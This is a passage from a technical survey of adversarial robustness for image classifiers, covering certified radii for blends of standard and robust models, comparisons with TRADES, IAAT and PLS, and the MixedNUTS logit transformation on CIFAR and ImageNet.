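A larger radius follows from applying the smoothing bound to the robust model's own probabilities and using the margin lemma afterwards. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the necessary bound. If a smoothed probability is q at x, then at any point within distance r it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The worst case is a base network that gives the class full probability on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to the perturbation,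 and none on the other. The robust model's lead within distance r is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − r/σ ) − Φ( Φ⁻¹(q₂) + r/σ ).

By the lemma, the blend's prediction does not change as long as this expression is at least (1 − α)/α. The expression decreases as r grows, so we can find the largest permitted r by bisection.

This radius is never smaller than the published one. Multiplying the worst-case base function by α gives another function with values between 0 and 1, and the published bound must hold for all such functions. The same argument applies to the runner-up. No one can prove a larger radius from q₁ and q₂ alone, because a base network with parallel boundaries can reach both worst cases at once, and an unrestricted standard model can then change the blend's prediction just beyond this radius.

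With the usual replacement of q₂ by 1 − q₁, the condition has a simple solution:

r = σ·( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2α)) ).

This is the unblended radius minus an amount that depends only on α and σ. The deduction is 0.14σ at α = 0.9, 0.32σ at α = 0.8 and 0.57σ at α = 0.7. For example, when q₁ = 0.9, q₂ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the unblended radius is 0.64. The published formula reduces it to 0.29, and the sharper one to 0.48.

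The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q₁, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and q₂ = 1 − q₁.

| q₁ | Unblended | Blend, sharper radius | Blend, published smoothing radius | Blend, Lipschitz radius with 0.80/σ | Blend, Lipschitz radius with 0.40/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
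| 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The gap is widest for inputs on which the robust model is most certain, which are the ones that matter for certified accuracy at large radii. The corrected Lipschitz radius is also larger than the published smoothing radius in every row, although Bai and colleagues introduced the smoothing radius as a tightening. At α = 0.9, the smoothing radius is the larger of the two for confident inputs. The sharper radius is the largest of the three in every case.

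More information about the base network can increase the radius further. Suppose that the network gives the top class 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2 on essentially every noisy copy of an image. A certificate that uses only the averages must allow for a network that gives the top class 1 on 80% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so at α = 0.8 it proves a radius of 0.52σ. Kumar and colleagues instead recorded how the scores were distributed and searched for the radius within which the average margin stays above a chosen value. They were certifying a classifier's confidence rather than a blend, but setting that value to (1 − α)/α gives exactly the condition that the margin lemma requires. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, their theorem gives a radius of about 1.7σ in this example. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that using the distribution certified clearly more images than using the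 averages alone.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Bai and colleagues tested their two published radii on CIFAR-10. They used the comparison already described, between a blend and a stand-alone smoothed model that has the same clean accuracy but uses less noise than the blend's robust half. The blend's standard half was a ResNet-152 that they had fine-tuned from a network trained on a much larger image collection. They estimated the smoothed probabilities as plain averages over 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

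They also replaced the standard model's probabilities with an all-or-nothing vote for its top class. This doesn't reduce any certified radius, since the lemma already allows for the worst possible output, and it raises clean accuracy by making the more accurate model more confident. Both this change and a better standard model help the certificate indirectly, because they let the blend reach a given clean accuracy with a larger α, which lowers the threshold.

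Under the Lipschitz radius, the stand-alone model certifies more images at small radii and the blend certifies more at large ones, so their certified-accuracy curves cross. Changing α and σ together moves the crossing point without changing clean accuracy, so a user can tune the blend for a particular radius. With the best combination of α and σ at each radius, the blend certified images at considerably larger radii than the stand-alone model did. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier run that used a ConvNeXt-T with 97.25% clean accuracy as the standard classifier. Halving the Lipschitz constant would double the radii on both curves, so they would still cross.

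With the smoothing radius, both classifiers had larger certified radii than under the Lipschitz bound, but the stand-alone model now certified more images than the blend. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that smoothed models are often correct but with low confidence under large perturbations, which makes them poorly suited to blending.

That explanation is partly right. The guaranteed margin is zero by definition at the edge of an unblended certificate, so a blend always loses an outer shell of each certified ball. But the published formula makes this shell look much thicker than it is. At α = 0.8, the formula cannot certify any image beyond 0.84σ, while the sharper radius is only 0.32σ smaller than the unblended radius for each image.

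In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet experiments, a smoothed model with σ = 1 certified 12% of images at a radius of 3. Their model with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy but could not certify any image beyond about 0.95, because even unanimous votes from 100,000 noisy copies do not prove that q₁ is 1. Suppose that the σ = 1 model's vote shares form the robust half of a blend. With α = 0.8, the sharper formula certifies those 12% of images at a radius of at least 2.68, while the published formula gives only 0.84. With α = 0.55, the radii are 1.66 and 0.13. By the sharper formula, then, both blends certify images at distances where the σ = 0.25 model certifies none. The blend with α = 0.55 would also almost certainly have more than 67% clean accuracy, because it gives so much weight to a good standard model.

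At radii near zero, the stand-alone model still certifies more images, whichever formula is used. The blend can certify only images that its noisier robust half classifies correctly, which is at most 44% here, against 67% for the stand-alone model. The sharper radius changes the second finding for this pair of models because the curves now cross, as they do under the Lipschitz bound. They probably cross on CIFAR-10 too, but finding where would require recomputing those curves.

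The noisier smoothed model on its own certifies at least as many images at every radius as any blend built on it. A blend adds clean accuracy, and the question is how much certified radius it loses in exchange.

### Certificates for other combinations of networks

The margin lemma applies noise, if any, only inside the robust half. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, instead combine the networks first and smooth the result, using an ensemble whose members all serve the same goal. They train each network with its own noise level, drawn from within 50% of a base value, and average the networks' class probabilities. One version weights each network by its certified accuracy on validation images. They then run the average as a single classifier on noisy copies of the input and compute a lower confidence bound on the top class's share of the votes. The classifier abstains unless that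 bound is above one half. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they report higher certified accuracy on average than the methods they compared it with, especially at larger radii.

Smoothing a two-model blend in this way would remove the margin threshold and the requirement that α be at least 1/2. The certificate would apply to the blend's own answer, including on images that only the standard model gets right. But the standard model would then have to classify thousands of noisy images instead of one clean one. Bai and colleagues point out that the best standard models are usually not trained on noisy images, so they may do badly inside a smoothed classifier. The blend could then lose much of the accuracy that the standard model was included to provide.

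Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a network's weights as well as its input, then classify by a vote among the resulting networks. They prove that, with high probability over the training data, the vote's error rate on new inputs is at most its error rate on the training set at a chosen margin, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. This holds even when the new inputs are perturbed within a certified radius. The bound and the radius both depend on the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices (the most that each layer can stretch its input), so Jin and colleagues add a training penalty to keep these norms small. The voting networks are all variations on one network, and none has the role of the standard model in a blend. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a bound for two mixture-of-experts models with different roles.

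Computation is a separate obstacle, since a smoothed robust half needs thousands of runs for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Soroush H., 2026) replaces most of this work with a proxy that needs a single run. The method uses unlabelled calibration images to choose the proxy's settings so that it rarely approves an input whose prediction an attack could flip. The proxy retains much of the certified performance of randomized smoothing at small radii. Running full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an input recovers the rest but saves less computation. The guarantee is weaker than the one in the margin lemma because it limits the rate of false approvals across future inputs and gives no proof for any single input.

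### Limits of the certificates

The lemma guarantees that the blend agrees with the robust model, but not that the robust model is right. If the robust model is confidently wrong at x, the same proof shows that the blend is wrong throughout the ball, whatever the standard model predicts.

The certificate also leaves out every image that only the standard model classifies correctly, although these images are the reason for blending. An arbitrarily small perturbation may change the standard model's answer, so the proof cannot rely on that model at any radius above zero. In the plots by Bai and colleagues, the blend's certified accuracy is therefore well below its clean accuracy even at the smallest radii. The blend may withstand attacks on some of these images, but proving this would also require a usable bound on the standard model. The certificates also assume a fixed α. A weight that varies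 with the input needs a guaranteed minimum, which replaces α in the formulas.

The CIFAR-10 radii are estimates, because Bai and colleagues used sample averages in place of the theorem's exact probabilities. According to Lin and colleagues, the usual lower bound for vote counts is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Kumar and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality for averaged scores. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality lowers q₁ by about 0.019. This reduces the sharper radius from 0.48 to 0.43 in the example with q₁ = 0.9, and from 1.39 to 0.87 when the estimated q₁ is 0.999. The correction affects large radii most, which is where the blend is supposed to do better. Stand-alone smoothed models need the same correction, so it may not change the ranking much, but without it the curves are not strictly certified accuracies.

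The local Lipschitz constants are further from being proved. Bai and colleagues estimated them for a wide network trained by TRADES, using twenty-step PGD to find how far each class probability could move within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The average was 3.986 per unit of perturbation, or 0.125 over the full budget. They took this as evidence that the certified radius is not small for such networks. If both relevant constants had this value, an image at α = 0.8 would need a margin of 0.50 for the certified radius to cover the full budget. The threshold accounts for 0.25 of that margin, and each of the two classes for 0.125.

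That reading is too generous, partly because PGD may miss the largest change, so the estimate can be too low. The figure is also an average over ten classes. The ten changes add up to about 1.25 on a typical image, and most of that probably comes from the predicted class and the classes that score closest to it. If the predicted class and the runner-up accounted for half of the total, an attack could reduce the margin by more than 0.6, rather than 0.25. The figure is also averaged over images, so it can't be used to prove anything about a particular image.

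For adversarially trained networks, the usual robust half in practice, the lemma is therefore conditional. The blend is safe wherever the robust model keeps its margin above the threshold, but nobody has proved where that is. An evaluator can attack the robust model alone and record the smallest margin found on each image. The share of images that stay correct and above the threshold estimates a robust accuracy that the blend should reach with any standard model, though a stronger attack could lower that estimate.

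## Why a fixed mixing weight improves the measured trade-off

The margin threshold determines which of the robust model's correct answers survive an attack on the blend, and which of the robust model's mistakes on unaltered images the standard model can correct. A fixed mixing weight improves the trade-off because the robust model's confidence differs greatly between these two groups of images.

### One threshold, two effects

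Suppose the standard model is always completely confident, and is right on unaltered images and wrong under attack. Let t = (1 − α)/α be the margin threshold.

Under attack, this is the margin lemma's worst case: the standard model gives probability 1 to a wrong class i, while the robust model still prefers the true class y. The blend is then right when

q_y − qᵢ > t.

On an unaltered image that the robust model gets wrong, the standard model gives probability 1 to y, and the robust model prefers some wrong class j. The blend gives y a probability of 1 − α + α·q_y and j a probability of α·q_j, so it is right when

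q_j − q_y < t.

Raising α lowers t, so more of the robust model's correct answers survive attack, but fewer of its errors on clean inputs get corrected. The second condition concerns the wrong class's lead over the true class, which can be larger than the margin if the true class is not the runner-up. For example, with class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, the margin is 0.05, but if the true class is the third, the standard model has to overcome a lead of 0.40.

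The blend does better than a straight line between the two models' results when the robust model's leads are larger on images where it withstands attack than on clean images it gets wrong. If these leads had the same distribution in both groups, a threshold that preserved 60% of the correct answers under attack would correct 40% of the clean errors, and the blend's results would fall on the line. In the ideal case, every lead in the first group would be above 0.5 and every lead in the second below it. A blend with α = 2/3 would then have the clean accuracy of the standard model and the robust accuracy of the robust one.

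### The measured margins

Bai and colleagues measured the margins of two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, one with standard training and one trained on images perturbed by twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack normally discards a perturbation that fails to change the prediction, so they modified it to return the perturbation that gave the smallest margin. They used only its two PGD-based attacks because the other two were slow and succeeded on no additional images.

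| | Unaltered images | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, accuracy | 95.28% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Standard model, mean margin when right | 0.982 | 0.602 | – |
| Standard model, mean margin when wrong | 0.698 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Robust model, accuracy | 83.53% | 44.17% | 40.75% |
| Robust model, mean margin when right | 0.854 | 0.768 | 0.774 |
| Robust model, mean margin when wrong | 0.434 | 0.635 | 0.553 |

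The robust model's mean margin is 0.774 on images it classifies correctly under AutoAttack and 0.434 on unaltered images it misclassifies. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. Most of its correct answers under attack are therefore close to certain, though a minority with small margins lower the mean, while most of its errors on unaltered images are made with low confidence.

The threshold equals the surviving answers' median margin, 0.933, at α = 0.52, so half of those answers are already safe at that weight, whatever the standard model outputs. It falls to the clean errors' median margin, 0.378, only at α = 0.73. Between those two weights, most surviving answers have margins above the threshold and most clean errors have margins below it.

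The mean margin also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, although a stronger attack on the robust model could reduce it. At α = 0.8 the threshold is 0.25. If more than about 30% of the surviving answers had margins below 0.25, the mean could not be as high as 0.774, even if all the other margins were 1. At least 70% of the 40.75% must therefore be safe, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 28% with any standard model. The actual figure is probably higher.

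The table also supports the assumption of a fully confident standard model. When the standard model is wrong under attack, its margin is about 0.99, so the worst case in the margin lemma is close to what happens in practice. Its margin averages 0.982 across all the unaltered images it classifies correctly, but may be smaller on the harder ones that the robust model gets wrong. The standard model would then fail to correct some of these errors even when the robust model's lead is below t.

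The difference in margins is probably due partly to how difficult the two groups are for this robust model. The images it classifies correctly under attack are the easiest 41% of the test set, and those it misclassifies even without an attack are the hardest 16%. It classifies the remaining images, about 43%, correctly only when they are not attacked. Their margins matter little to the trade-off, because the robust model already misclassifies them under attack and both models are usually right on the unaltered versions. Adversarial training may add to the difference, because the cross-entropy loss rewards high confidence in correct answers on attacked images and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

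The robust model can also correct the standard model's mistakes. On unaltered images, the standard model's mean margin falls to 0.698 when it is wrong, while the robust model's mean margin is 0.854 when it is right. The robust model also has the larger weight. Few images are affected, because the standard model misclassifies fewer than 5% of them.

### Accuracy as the mixing weight rises

Bai and colleagues swept α from 0 to 1 for the same kind of ResNet-18 pair, using twenty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When the attack used the gradient of the whole blend, robust accuracy jumped from near zero to more than 30% around α = 0.5, over two-thirds of the robust model's accuracy under the same attack. Beyond that point, clean accuracy fell much more slowly than robust accuracy had risen.

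Robust accuracy jumps because many surviving answers have margins near 1, so a threshold slightly below 1 is enough to protect them. Clean accuracy declines gradually because the robust model's wrong answers on clean inputs lead by widely varying amounts, so each small increase in α makes only a few more of them impossible for the standard model to correct.

They also attacked each half separately and tested the blend on the resulting images.

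| Gradient the attack follows | Blend's accuracy as α rises |
|---|---|
| Standard model only | Rises |
| Robust model only | Falls |
| Whole blend | Rises |

A perturbation computed from the standard model's gradient does little harm to the robust model, so giving the robust model more weight helps against such an attack. Conversely, Bai and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at the robust model are mostly harmless to the standard one. An effective attack on the blend has to use the same perturbation to mislead the standard model and shrink the robust model's margin.

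Attacking each model separately also checks for gradient masking. If the blend's gradients were useless, perturbations computed on one model would lower the blend's accuracy more than an attack on the blend itself. For α above 0.55, neither model's perturbations did. This is evidence against masking at the weights people would use, but the steepest part of the curve, just above α = 0.5, is less certain. The margins provide separate evidence there, because they come from attacks on the robust model alone, where blending could not have masked the gradients. They imply a robust accuracy of at least 20% by α = 0.52.

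### Other robust models

One pair of small networks is weak evidence of a general pattern. In their conference paper, Bai and colleagues report that blending halved the robust model's clean error and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack in all three settings they used to compare trust terms. With the clean accuracies in the table above, a blend on the straight line between the two models would keep only 30% of the robust model's accuracy under attack when it halved the clean error.

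Bai and colleagues also report one point on the curve for a fixed weight. They blended a standard ResNet-18 with 95.28% clean accuracy and a TRADES network with 84.92%, using a constant α tuned to give 90% clean accuracy. The blend had 52.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The TRADES network alone has about 57%, so a straight line between the two networks would give about 29%. The reported α is 1.763, which must be on a log-odds scale and corresponds to about 0.85. The threshold is then only 0.17, yet the blend still removed a third of the TRADES network's clean errors, so many of those errors must have very small leads.

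A mixing weight that works well for one robust model can be far too low for another, so α has to be tuned for each pair of classifiers. The leads on clean errors need to be smaller than the margins that survive attack, but both can be small in absolute terms, in which case the useful range of α lies closer to 1. For a blend built on one of the strongest CIFAR-10 robust models, Bai and colleagues let α vary with the input but kept it between 0.96 and 1, where the threshold is at most 0.042.

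The ResNet-18 in the table is probably more confident than most robust models because it overfits. Bai and colleagues report that, under ten-step PGD, their robust ResNet-18 had 93.01% accuracy on training images and 45.55% on test images. A network that fits its training set this closely tends to give high probabilities everywhere. The ResNet-18's median of 0.933 is therefore probably not typical, and neither is a jump in robust accuracy right at α = 0.5.

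Randomized smoothing models may lack the favourable pattern, as Bai and colleagues suspected from the models' certified radii. The concern is reasonable, but the radii are weak evidence about the margins because the published formula explains part of what they found. If a robust model's correct answers under attack had margins as small as those of its clean errors, no fixed α could separate the two groups. Measuring the margins on a validation set, with and without attack, would reveal this before anyone built the blend.

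### Comparison with TRADES, IAAT and PLS

Bai and colleagues also compared blending with TRADES, which trains a single network for a better trade-off. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a network common in robustness research. They used the published TRADES model with β = 6 and trained three more with β = 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 0.3. They then blended the β = 0 and β = 6 models, so the two methods had the same end points and differed only in how they moved between them. In the middle of the range, the blend had clearly higher accuracy under twenty-step PGD than TRADES at the same clean accuracy.

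The other two competing methods each produce a single model, with no parameter for adjusting the trade-off. Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT) gives each training image its own attack budget. Properly Learned Smoothening (PLS) averages a network's weights during training and smooths its logits using other trained networks. Bai and colleagues trained an IAAT model on the same architecture but took the PLS figures from the original PLS paper. Both methods performed close to the blend's curve.

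The blend's trade-off curve passes through the IAAT result at 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% robust accuracy, so the blend is no better at that point. With a lower α, it reaches about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy. That is 31% fewer clean errors than IAAT, but almost four points less robust accuracy. The value of this exchange depends on the application, but IAAT offers no simple way to make it.

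The comparison has several weaknesses. The blend runs two WideResNets for each prediction, while each model it is compared with runs one, so the blend needs twice the computation and memory. Adversarial training benefits from larger networks, so a single network of twice the size might have closed some of the gap. Only two TRADES models lie between the end points, so much of that curve is interpolated.

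The evaluation also used PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack. The β = 6 TRADES network has 53.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, about four points less than under PGD, so the blend's 53.73% and the IAAT figure probably overestimate their true robust accuracy. The blend's advantage over TRADES in the middle of the range is large enough that it would probably remain under a stronger attack, but the blend and IAAT are tied under PGD, and either could be ahead under AutoAttack.

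A practical advantage of blending is that either model can be replaced. When Bai and colleagues replaced the β = 0 network with a ConvNeXt-T of similar size and higher clean accuracy, the whole curve improved without further training of the robust model. IAAT and PLS, which compete with blending, could also provide components for it. For example, the robust model could be an IAAT model.

How much a blend can gain depends on how many images only the standard model gets right. For the ResNet-18 pair, these make up at least 12% of the test set. The best robust models on CIFAR-10 now come much closer to standard accuracy, so a blend has less accuracy to recover. Bai and colleagues therefore expect blending to help most on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

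### Attacks not seen in training

Most robust models are trained against one kind of perturbation and do worse against others. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models for this weakness, including a blend by Bai and colleagues. The blend combined a standard ResNet-152 with a large robust network (WideResNet-70-16) trained with TRADES on extra synthetic images.

The benchmark uses six attacks that the CIFAR-10 models did not train against. Two keep the usual form but change the budget, to 12/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two images look. ReColor shifts an image's colours, and StAdv distorts its geometry slightly. The benchmark also applies the usual attack to shifted images, which come from other collections with the same classes or have added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. Accuracies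 are in per cent.

| | Robust half alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Usual attack, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Six unseen attacks, average | 35.8 | 46.7 |
| Shifted images, no attack | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Shifted images, usual attack | 44.4 | 43.3 |

The blend scored 10.9 points higher than its robust classifier alone against the unseen attacks, and about a point lower on shifted images under the usual attack. Its average over the two kinds of shift was the highest among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, including its robust classifier. Across these models, robustness to unseen attacks rises roughly in line with robustness to the usual one, and Li and colleagues found the blend 9.4 points above that trend. Bai and colleagues cite the result as evidence that blending improves the trade-off.

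This blend's gain of 10.9 points against unseen attacks is surprisingly large. Its mixing weight varies with the input but never falls below 0.96, so the standard model can overrule the robust one only where the robust model puts a wrong class ahead of the true class by less than 0.042. To produce this gain, the attacks would have to leave the robust model almost undecided on a large share of images while the standard model still gave the right answer. That is possible, since attacks on a robust model often do little to a standard one, but these attacks had access to the whole blend and could have pushed the wrong class further ahead.

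Another explanation may be that the attacks work less well on a blend than on a single network. For the usual budget, Li and colleagues used a fast attack called MM5, which on average gives accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. On the robust half, the two attacks give 70.7% and 70.69%. On the blend, MM5 gives 69.5%, while Bai and colleagues report 68.06% under AutoAttack. This 1.4-point difference is small, but it is about four standard deviations above the average difference that Li and colleagues found across public models. If the other attacks overestimate the blend's accuracy by more, part of the 10.9 points reflects weak attacks rather than robustness. Testing the blend against unseen attacks adapted to it would settle the question, and a test with a constant α would show whether the gain depends on varying the weight.

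## Reshaping the models' confidence before mixing

A blend works because the robust model is usually more confident in the correct answers it keeps under attack than in its mistakes on unaltered images. Before averaging the two models' probabilities, Bai and colleagues' MixedNUTS widens this difference by applying a fixed formula to each model's logits, so neither network needs further training. Changing only a single classifier's confidence never changes its top class, but in a blend it can change which model determines the answer when the two disagree.

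### Full confidence for the standard model

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by a constant T before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident. As T approaches 0, the output becomes one-hot, with all the probability on the top class. Bai and colleagues used this one-hot output in their certified CIFAR-10 comparison, and MixedNUTS uses T = 0 for the standard model.

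The standard model's confidence in its wrong answers under attack is already almost 100%, so raising its confidence to 100% on every input mainly helps its correct answers on unaltered images. This also simplifies the analysis, because the standard model then adds exactly 1 − α to the class it predicts and nothing to the rest.

The measured benefit is tiny, at three more correct images out of 1,000. On this CIFAR-100 sample, with the blend's clean accuracy held at 82.8%, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.3% at T = 1, 41.4% at T = 0.5 and 41.6% at T = 0. Setting T = 0 has a more practical advantage: the blend then needs only the standard model's predicted class, so even a large vision-language model with hidden weights could be used.

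### A nonlinear transformation for the robust model

Temperature scaling suits the robust model less well because it sharpens confident and unconfident predictions alike. MixedNUTS instead applies a transformation with three constants, s, p and c:

z = normalized logits of the robust model
u = GELU(z + c)
new logit = s · sign(u) · |u|ᵖ

Normalization subtracts the mean of the logits and divides by their standard deviation, so the same constants work for every image. On ImageNet, the mean and standard deviation come from only the top 250 classes, because the hundreds of irrelevant classes would distort them. The shift c is negative in practice. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The power p then magnifies numbers above 1 and shrinks those below it, and s sets the overall scale.

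The next table follows two ten-class predictions through these steps, with c = −1, p = 4 and s = 0.5. One prediction has a clear top class, and in the other the top two classes are close.

| | Clear winner | Two competing classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized logits | 3.00; nine at −0.33 | 2.20; 1.78; eight at −0.50 |
| Margin before the transformation | 0.730 | 0.155 |
| After adding c | 2.00; nine at −1.33 | 1.20; 0.78; eight at −1.50 |
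| After GELU | 1.95; nine at −0.12 | 1.06; 0.61; eight at −0.10 |
| After the fourth power | 14.59; nine near 0 | 1.27; 0.14; eight near 0 |
| After multiplying by s | 7.30; nine near 0 | 0.64; 0.07; eight near 0 |
| Margin after the transformation | 0.993 | 0.074 |

The large margin grows and the small one shrinks, while the top class stays the same in both. Doubling the normalized logits (temperature scaling with T = 0.5) would instead raise both margins, the large one to 0.987 and the small one to 0.385.

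Suppose the prediction with a clear winner is correct and made under attack, while the prediction with two competing classes is an error on a clean image, with the true class in second place. Before the transformation, the blend gets both images right only if α is between 0.58 and 0.87. Afterwards, any α between 0.50 and 0.93 works. Margins vary across real images, so a wider range lets a single weight work for more of them.

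Most of the benefit comes from the power. When Bai and colleagues replaced GELU with a linear function on CIFAR-100, the best result was nearly as good, but it needed a power of 10.5 instead of 3.57. Such large powers can cause numerical errors, and GELU makes them unnecessary.

### The optimization problem

The three constants and the mixing weight come from a single optimization problem. Writing t for the margin threshold (1 − α)/α, the task is to choose s, p, c and α so as to

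minimise the share of the robust model's clean errors with a margin of at least t,

while at least a share β of its correct answers under attack keep a margin of at least t.

All margins are measured after the transformation, and the margins under attack are the smallest an attacker can reach. The user sets β according to how much of the robust model's accuracy under attack the blend must keep. Bai and colleagues chose 98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet.

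The real goal is the highest clean accuracy for a given robust accuracy, but pursuing it directly would require a new attack on the blend for every candidate setting. Two assumptions make it possible to work with the robust model alone:

- On unaltered images, the standard model is right whenever the robust model is.
- The transformation never changes the robust model's predicted class.

Bai and colleagues use the second assumption to prove that any solution gives a blend with at least β times the robust model's robust accuracy. This follows from the margin lemma, because a share β of the surviving answers stays above the threshold.

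The other theorem concerns clean accuracy. It uses the first assumption and also requires the robust model's margin on its clean errors to be independent of whether the standard model is right. Under these conditions, minimising the share of those errors with margins above the threshold maximises the blend's clean accuracy. Where the robust model is right, the standard model agrees and the blend is right too, so only the robust model's errors matter. The blend can correct an error with a margin below the threshold if the standard model is right, and independence means this holds for a constant fraction of such errors. If independence fails, the share can be calculated using only the errors on inputs that the standard model classifies correctly, but the constants then depend on that particular standard model.

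The proof has a small gap. It counts a clean error as correctable whenever the robust model's margin is below t, but the blend has to overcome the wrong class's lead over the true class, which can be larger. Replacing the margin with that lead would close the gap and require no new information, because the labels of the tuning images are known.

The assumption about predicted classes holds almost exactly. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so it can reorder low-scoring classes, but the transformation changed the robust models' clean accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

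### The algorithm

The search needs one expensive step and many cheap ones.

1. Run the robust model on a set of labelled images, usually 1,000, and save its normalized logits for those it misclassifies.
2. Attack the robust model once with the margin-minimising version of AutoAttack, and save the logits for the attacked images it still classifies correctly.
3. Try eight values each of s, p and c, which makes 512 combinations. For each, transform the saved logits and find the margin q that a share β of the attacked answers reach or exceed.
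4. Record the share of clean errors with a margin of at least q, and keep the combination with the lowest share.
5. Set α = 1/(1 + q), which makes the margin threshold equal to q.

The constraint always holds with equality at the best setting, because any slack would allow a lower α and a higher threshold, making more clean errors correctable. This is why α needs no separate search. The attack on 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor, while the grid search took under ten seconds on a laptop. A user who wants a different balance can change β and repeat only the grid search.

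The chosen values of α are 0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.997 for ImageNet, so the thresholds are only about 0.001, 0.014 and 0.003. The standard model has almost no weight, but this is enough to correct many of the robust model's errors on clean images because the transformation brings them so close to a tie.

On CIFAR-10, s, p and c all ended at the edge of the search grid, so a wider grid might find something better. The grid may also explain why Bai and colleagues found nearly the same values for three CIFAR-10 robust models, since s = 5 and c = −1.1 were the limits of the grid reported for CIFAR-10. This weakens their conclusion that someone without access to a model's gradients could borrow the constants from a similar model.

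The threshold also depends on very few images. About 430 of the 1,000 CIFAR-100 images are still classified correctly under attack, and the 1.5% of those that may fall below the threshold amount to six or seven images. Tuning on 300 images made little difference, but tuning on 100 raised the blend's clean accuracy from 82.8% to 85.1% and lowered its robust accuracy from 41.6% to 39.5%. Tuning on 1,000 images showed no clear sign of overfitting. On both CIFAR datasets, robust accuracy was slightly higher on images outside the tuning set. On ImageNet it was 2.9 points lower, which could be chance in a sample of that size.

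### Accuracy, robustness and cost

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues paired a strong standard model with the most robust model verified on RobustBench at the time. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the last two columns give the change in error rate relative to the robust model.

| | Standard model, clean | Robust model, clean / AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, clean / AutoAttack | Clean errors | Errors under attack |
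|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | −28.53% | +4.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | −31.72% | +1.52% |
| ImageNet | 86.18 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | −12.14% | +2.62% |

The best result is on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87. This closes about half the gap to the standard model's clean accuracy, compared with a little over a third on the other two datasets.

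On CIFAR-100, the blend's actual gain is close to what the theory predicts. The search left 50% of the robust model's clean errors above the threshold. If the assumptions held exactly, the blend would therefore gain half of the 16.16-point gap between the two models, or 8.1 points.

All three blends fell short of the guaranteed robust accuracy. In the order of the table, they kept 98.1%, 98.0% and 98.2% of their robust models' accuracy under attack, against targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%. They probably missed because the algorithm measures margins under an attack on the normalized robust model, before the transformation. When Bai and colleagues attacked the transformed CIFAR-100 model directly, the share of clean errors above the threshold rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, because meeting the same β required a lower threshold. By the calculation above, the expected gain in clean accuracy would then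 be about 5.4 points. Bai and colleagues describe the mismatch between the two attacks as benign because the search still finds good constants, but it means the theorem does not cover the α they used.

MixedNUTS improves on a plain blend of the same models. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the plain blend had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS had 82.8% and 41.6%. Changing the weight α in a plain blend raises one kind of accuracy but lowers the other, so probably no weight would match both MixedNUTS figures. Using GELU without the fitted constants gave only 77.9% and 40.4%.

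Bai and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison with TRADES, and MixedNUTS had the best trade-off curve, followed by the plain blend. This time they also trained a larger TRADES network that matched the blend in parameter count and computation per prediction. It did no better than the original network. They suggest that the training schedule was wrong for its size, which makes it a weak control. With suitable training, size does help. One method in the RobustBench model list reaches 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 70.69% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The experiment shows that extra computation doesn't automatically improve the trade-off, but a well-trained network of equal size might still narrow the gap.

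The extra computation per prediction is 24.79% on CIFAR-10, where the robust model takes about four times as much computation as the standard one. The increase is 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet, where the two models take about the same amount.

### Attacking a blend with missing gradients

A one-hot output stays constant until the predicted class changes, so its gradient is zero. An attacker who followed the blend's gradient would learn nothing about how to mislead the standard model. GELU is also nearly flat for many negative inputs, which can hide the robust model's gradient. MixedNUTS therefore introduces gradient masking by design, and ordinary AutoAttack would overstate its robustness.

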